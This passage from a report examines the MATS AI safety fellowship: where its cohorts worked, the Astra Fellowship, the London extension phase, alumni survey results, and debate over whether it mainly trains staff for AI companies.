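| Research phase | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Staff support | Confidential coaching | Research managers |
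| Mentors returning from earlier cohorts | 10 of 15 | 7 of 23 |
| Scholars who were students | 30% | 48% |
| Projects or talks on mechanistic interpretability | about 20% | 37% |
| Average likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9 out of 10 | 9.2 out of 10 |
| Net promoter score | +69 | +74 |

The winter cohort was slightly happier, but in a group of 60 a five-point rise in the net promoter score amounts to three people answering 9 instead of 8. Any of the changes in the table could have caused that, and so could a change in social events. Some summer scholars had wanted more time with the rest of the cohort, so MATS planned more social events near the start of the winter programme. If the winter scholars did become closer, either the campus or the events could be the reason.

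The summer cohort was better suited to studying the effect of housing, because most of its scholars shared the same office but only some lived at Lighthaven. Rocket and colleagues do not report whether the two groups answered differently.

### The Astra Fellowship

In January 2024, while MATS was at Lighthaven, Constellation started its own programme, the Astra Fellowship. About 20 people worked with experienced advisers in the Constellation office from 8 January, the day MATS's research phase began, until 1 April. A second programme gave desks to about 20 visiting researchers until 1 March. Constellation paid for travel and housing, and set the same stipend rate as MATS.

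When a prospective applicant asked how to choose between Astra and MATS, a reply on behalf of MATS stressed its larger cohort, wider range of research, dedicated support staff, alumni network and four-month extension. It recommended Astra to people interested in AI governance or forecasting AI development, fields in which MATS had no mentors that winter. Another reply said the main differences were the advisers and the location, since Astra fellows could talk to the researchers who regularly worked at Constellation. MATS had had an office next door to Constellation a few months earlier.

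The two programmes also drew on the same small group of mentors. In its reply, MATS named four people who were to mentor in both: Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. Only Hubinger appears in the list of MATS mentors that Rocket and colleagues published afterwards, and they do not explain what happened to the other three. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, and at least one scholar would have gone to Astra. For these people, MATS changed only which of two fairly similar programmes in the same city they took part in.

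Astra would have been a better comparison for Lighthaven than the summer cohort, because it ran at the same time and placed its fellows among established researchers, but no surveys asked both groups the same questions. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That is about 16 of roughly 20 people, many of whom might have found such work without the fellowship.

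## The cohorts of 2024 and 2025, and what the programme left in Berkeley

Scholars in the summer 2024, winter 2024-25 and summer 2025 cohorts still did their main research mostly in Berkeley, but MATS's programme pages do not list the buildings they used. Most of those who stayed for an extension spent it outside Berkeley.

### Where the later cohorts worked and lived

For summer 2024, MATS's *Program Overview* listed a shared office, shared housing and a full-time community manager. *Apply to MATS 7.0* and *Apply to MATS 8.0* listed much the same for the next two cohorts, plus meals. None of the three gives an address, so the winter 2023-24 cohort is the last one known to have used Lighthaven. A forum user wrote in 2025 that Lighthaven hosted programmes such as MATS, but may have meant that earlier cohort.

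If MATS did return to Lighthaven, it probably got less help from Lightcone's donors. Income from the campus covered about 70% of its costs in 2024. In 2025, the campus's busiest year so far, Lightcone Infrastructure took in about $3.2 million against $3.6 million in expenses, or almost 90%. In 2024, organisers thought that hosting an event at Lighthaven was worth, on average, about twice what the event added to Lightcone's costs. Lightcone Infrastructure charged the midpoint between the two, about one and a half times the added cost, and expected to charge more in later years.

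As the cohorts grew, MATS stopped giving every scholar a ten-minute talk at the symposium. For the 98 scholars of summer 2025, such talks would have taken more than 16 hours. That cohort's symposium had ten spotlight talks and a poster session for everyone's projects, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page.

Many of the mentors were also from organisations outside Berkeley. In November 2024, MATS listed 34 mentors for the coming winter. Seven belonged to Redwood Research, CHAI, FAR AI or MIRI, which all had a base in Berkeley. Another 13 worked for Google DeepMind or for Anthropic, which is just across the bay. Others came from the UK government's AI safety institute, the University of Cambridge and MIT. Many scholars were now in Berkeley more for the rest of the cohort and the wider research community than for their own mentor.

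It is unclear exactly when London became a second site for the research phase. The two notices for summer 2025 conflict, and the one that DMANET circulated may have named London only because of the extension. According to the *Summer 2025* page, the research phase takes place in both cities, with most people in Berkeley. But the page's answers to common questions seem to describe later cohorts, since they refer to a 12-week programme and the summer 2025 programme lasted ten.

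MATS made the change definite by the following cohort, advertising offices in Berkeley and London and a 12-week research programme. Twelve weeks is 84 days, less than a week under the limit for visitors on the US visa waiver. Berkeley remained the main site. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for the programme, says that most scholars will work there that summer, and that London is for some scholars with mentors in Britain and for anyone who cannot get a US visa.

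### The extension phase

London was the usual place for the extension long before it hosted the research phase. After the winter 2023-24 programme at Lighthaven, 50 scholars applied to continue from April to July 2024, and MATS accepted 36, ten more than in the previous extension. About 16 of them worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, and another 16 worked remotely. Only four (11%) worked at FAR Labs in Berkeley.

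By these figures, the London share was 45%. MATS had earlier given it as 56%, which would be 20 people. Most likely, the earlier figure was based on scholars' spring plans, and about four of them later chose to work remotely. Some scholars who signed up for a desk seldom used it. Of the London scholars who reported on their office use, 58% worked there regularly, 25% less often, and 17% hardly ever or not at all.

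Immigration rules were one reason for choosing London. The research phase took most of the time allowed under the US visa waiver, while in Britain scholars could get permission to do independent research for up to six months. London also had the largest group of AI safety researchers outside the Bay Area, and its time zone suited some mentors.

Some scholars who were already in the United States also chose to work remotely rather than from the Berkeley office, so visas were not the only cause. These scholars gave no reason beyond personal preference. A few remote scholars got access to FAR Labs or Constellation, so slightly more than four scholars may have spent time in Berkeley.

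Scholars who did the extension in London gave weekly lightning talks at LISA, heard from organisations such as Apollo Research, and visited Google DeepMind's offices to discuss their projects with its safety researchers. They spent ten weeks in Berkeley and then about four months in London. The extension of six to twelve months that MATS introduced in 2025 made the London portion longer still.

Many scholars also finished their research during the extension, so much of the work that began in Berkeley was completed elsewhere. These scholars described the Berkeley phase as a time to explore ideas and start projects, and most felt they were far from publishable results when it ended. One, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it allowed more time to work independently and collaborate with other mentors' scholars. About three-quarters of extension scholars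 published their results in some form, including blog posts and code.

### What alumni reported

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

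People who had left the field had less reason to answer, so 78% is probably too high for alumni as a whole. In the extreme case where none of the roughly half who did not respond worked on alignment, the true figure would be 36%.

It is also hard to tell how much of this was due to MATS. Among those who had published, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, since "possibly" is a weak claim.

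The survey better supports the idea that scholars benefit from one another. For 82% of respondents, other scholars were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, while 72% said the same of mentorship. Some 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. One respondent said the sense of community had helped them refine their ideas in ways they never could have "if I weren't in Berkeley". Another felt much more "in the alignment world" and expected being part of the community to make them work harder and aim big life decisions towards AI safety.

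Fifteen percent of respondents reported making none of the types of connection that MATS asked about. One person called the experience slightly negative because it had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether that was useful to learn.

In its advertisement for the cohort after summer 2025, MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. The 80% figure is close to the survey's, but the advertisement may define the field more broadly, and it is unclear how MATS counted people it had lost touch with.

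None of these figures shows how many alumni stayed in Berkeley. The employers MATS names in the advertisement include Redwood Research in Berkeley, Anthropic in San Francisco and Apollo Research in London. Alumni can also work independently from almost anywhere. One survey respondent said that MATS had led them to join LISA, a community in London, where they had made many of their other connections.

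### Where some of them went

MATS publishes profiles of some of its alumni. It presumably chose people who had done well, so the profiles show possible careers rather than typical ones.

Johannes Treutlein, from the summer 2022 cohort, began a PhD at CHAI in Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, testing its alignment methods. Cody Rushing, an undergraduate in Texas, worked with Buck Shlegeris and Redwood Research on AI control, meaning methods for preventing harm even from AI systems that cannot be trusted. He planned to continue that research after the summer.

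After his two cohorts, Thomas Larsen continued his work at MIRI in Berkeley, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. He later joined the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. His work there kept him in touch with the people around MATS. Two of the project's members were listed as mentors for winter 2024-25, and Lightcone, whose offices had hosted Larsen's first cohort, built the website for the project's widely read scenario *AI 2027*.

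Marius Hobbhahn, who was in the winter 2022-23 cohort, runs Apollo Research in London and says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. He says founders need to know and trust one another, and that it is hard to find people who share a research agenda and are also pleasant to work with. At MATS, the future founders could watch one another's research progress and get to know each other before committing to anything. This is a more specific argument for a shared site than the general praise in most testimonials.

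Timaeus is a more doubtful case. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, was in the same cohort as Hobbhahn. He became interested in how AI systems develop during training and helped organise two conferences, which led to the group's research agenda. But in the alumni survey, the respondent who reported the founding of Timaeus thought a similar agenda would probably have appeared anyway, and that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

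MATS's records are inconsistent about which cohort produced Decode Research, an organisation that builds tools for studying the inside of neural networks. The alumni profile *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* lists it as a result of the summer 2024 programme. Elsewhere, MATS says that a scholar from the spring 2024 extension co-founded it, which would place that scholar in the previous cohort.

### Did MATS mainly train staff for AI companies?

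The career fair survey showed that scholars were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some readers then asked whether MATS was mainly supplying staff to the companies that build the most powerful AI, and a commenter called Akash raised this with Ryan Kidd in the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

Kidd accepted that some scholars might be attracted by money or status, but said that most were strongly committed to reducing the risks from AI. Mentors had rated this commitment out of 10 for each scholar in the winter cohort. The median was 8, and 85% received at least 6. A 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated by the risks but might give up the work if it became too inconvenient.

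Another commenter was not reassured, because many of the mentors worked at these companies themselves or closely with people who did. Kidd replied that company mentors had rated their scholars lower, at an average of 7.3 compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Of the scholars rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at one of the companies, compared with 27% of the rest. He thought company mentors were probably both better at noticing weak commitment and more likely to have scholars who were weakly committed.

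The commenter thought the second explanation was much more likely. If it is right, Kidd's numbers partly support the original worry. They make it less likely that company mentors simply gave high marks to people like themselves, but they also suggest that less committed scholars were more likely to work with those mentors. Both conclusions are uncertain because the low-rated group probably had fewer than ten people.

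Kidd also argued that the companies' safety teams should be larger and more experienced, and that MATS helped with both. A senior researcher could work with a scholar for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to hire them. Kidd admitted that scholars who joined a company might come to care less about safety, or find it hard to raise the alarm, and said that MATS was planning a workshop on this.

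Few alumni seemed to have moved into making AI more capable. Kidd put the share at 3.7% of those surveyed, while MATS later reported 1.4%, or one person out of 72. In a correction, MATS listed three people, two of whom had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, although one of them also worked on alignment.

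About five months after the spring 2024 extension ended, 18 of its scholars answered follow-up questions. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. One person did join such a company, in a technical job unrelated to safety. Three of the 18 had no paid work. These results do not fit the view that the programme mainly supplies staff to AI companies, but they cover only half of one extension cohort and give little information about where its members worked later.

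Akash clarified that he was asking whether this was the best use of MATS compared with training people for government and policy. Kidd replied that the obstacle was a lack of mentors. Two policy researchers had joined in winter 2022-23, but neither took scholars beyond the training phase. MATS approached seven people for summer 2023, but only one was interested, and it had little success the following winter. It then contacted 25 more and had confirmed four governance mentors for summer 2024. Kidd also encouraged alumni who wanted to start organisations, but said good founders were hard to attract or train.

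He thought that other fellowships were already using many of the available policy mentors. He also suspected that some stayed away because of MATS's association with alignment research and with Berkeley's rationalist and longtermist scene, the community around LessWrong and others focused on the distant future. MATS was considering ways to support researchers who did not want that association. Being in Berkeley gave scholars easy access to technical researchers, but it may therefore have made policy mentors harder to recruit. Still, six of the 34 mentors listed for winter 2024-25 worked on governance and strategy.
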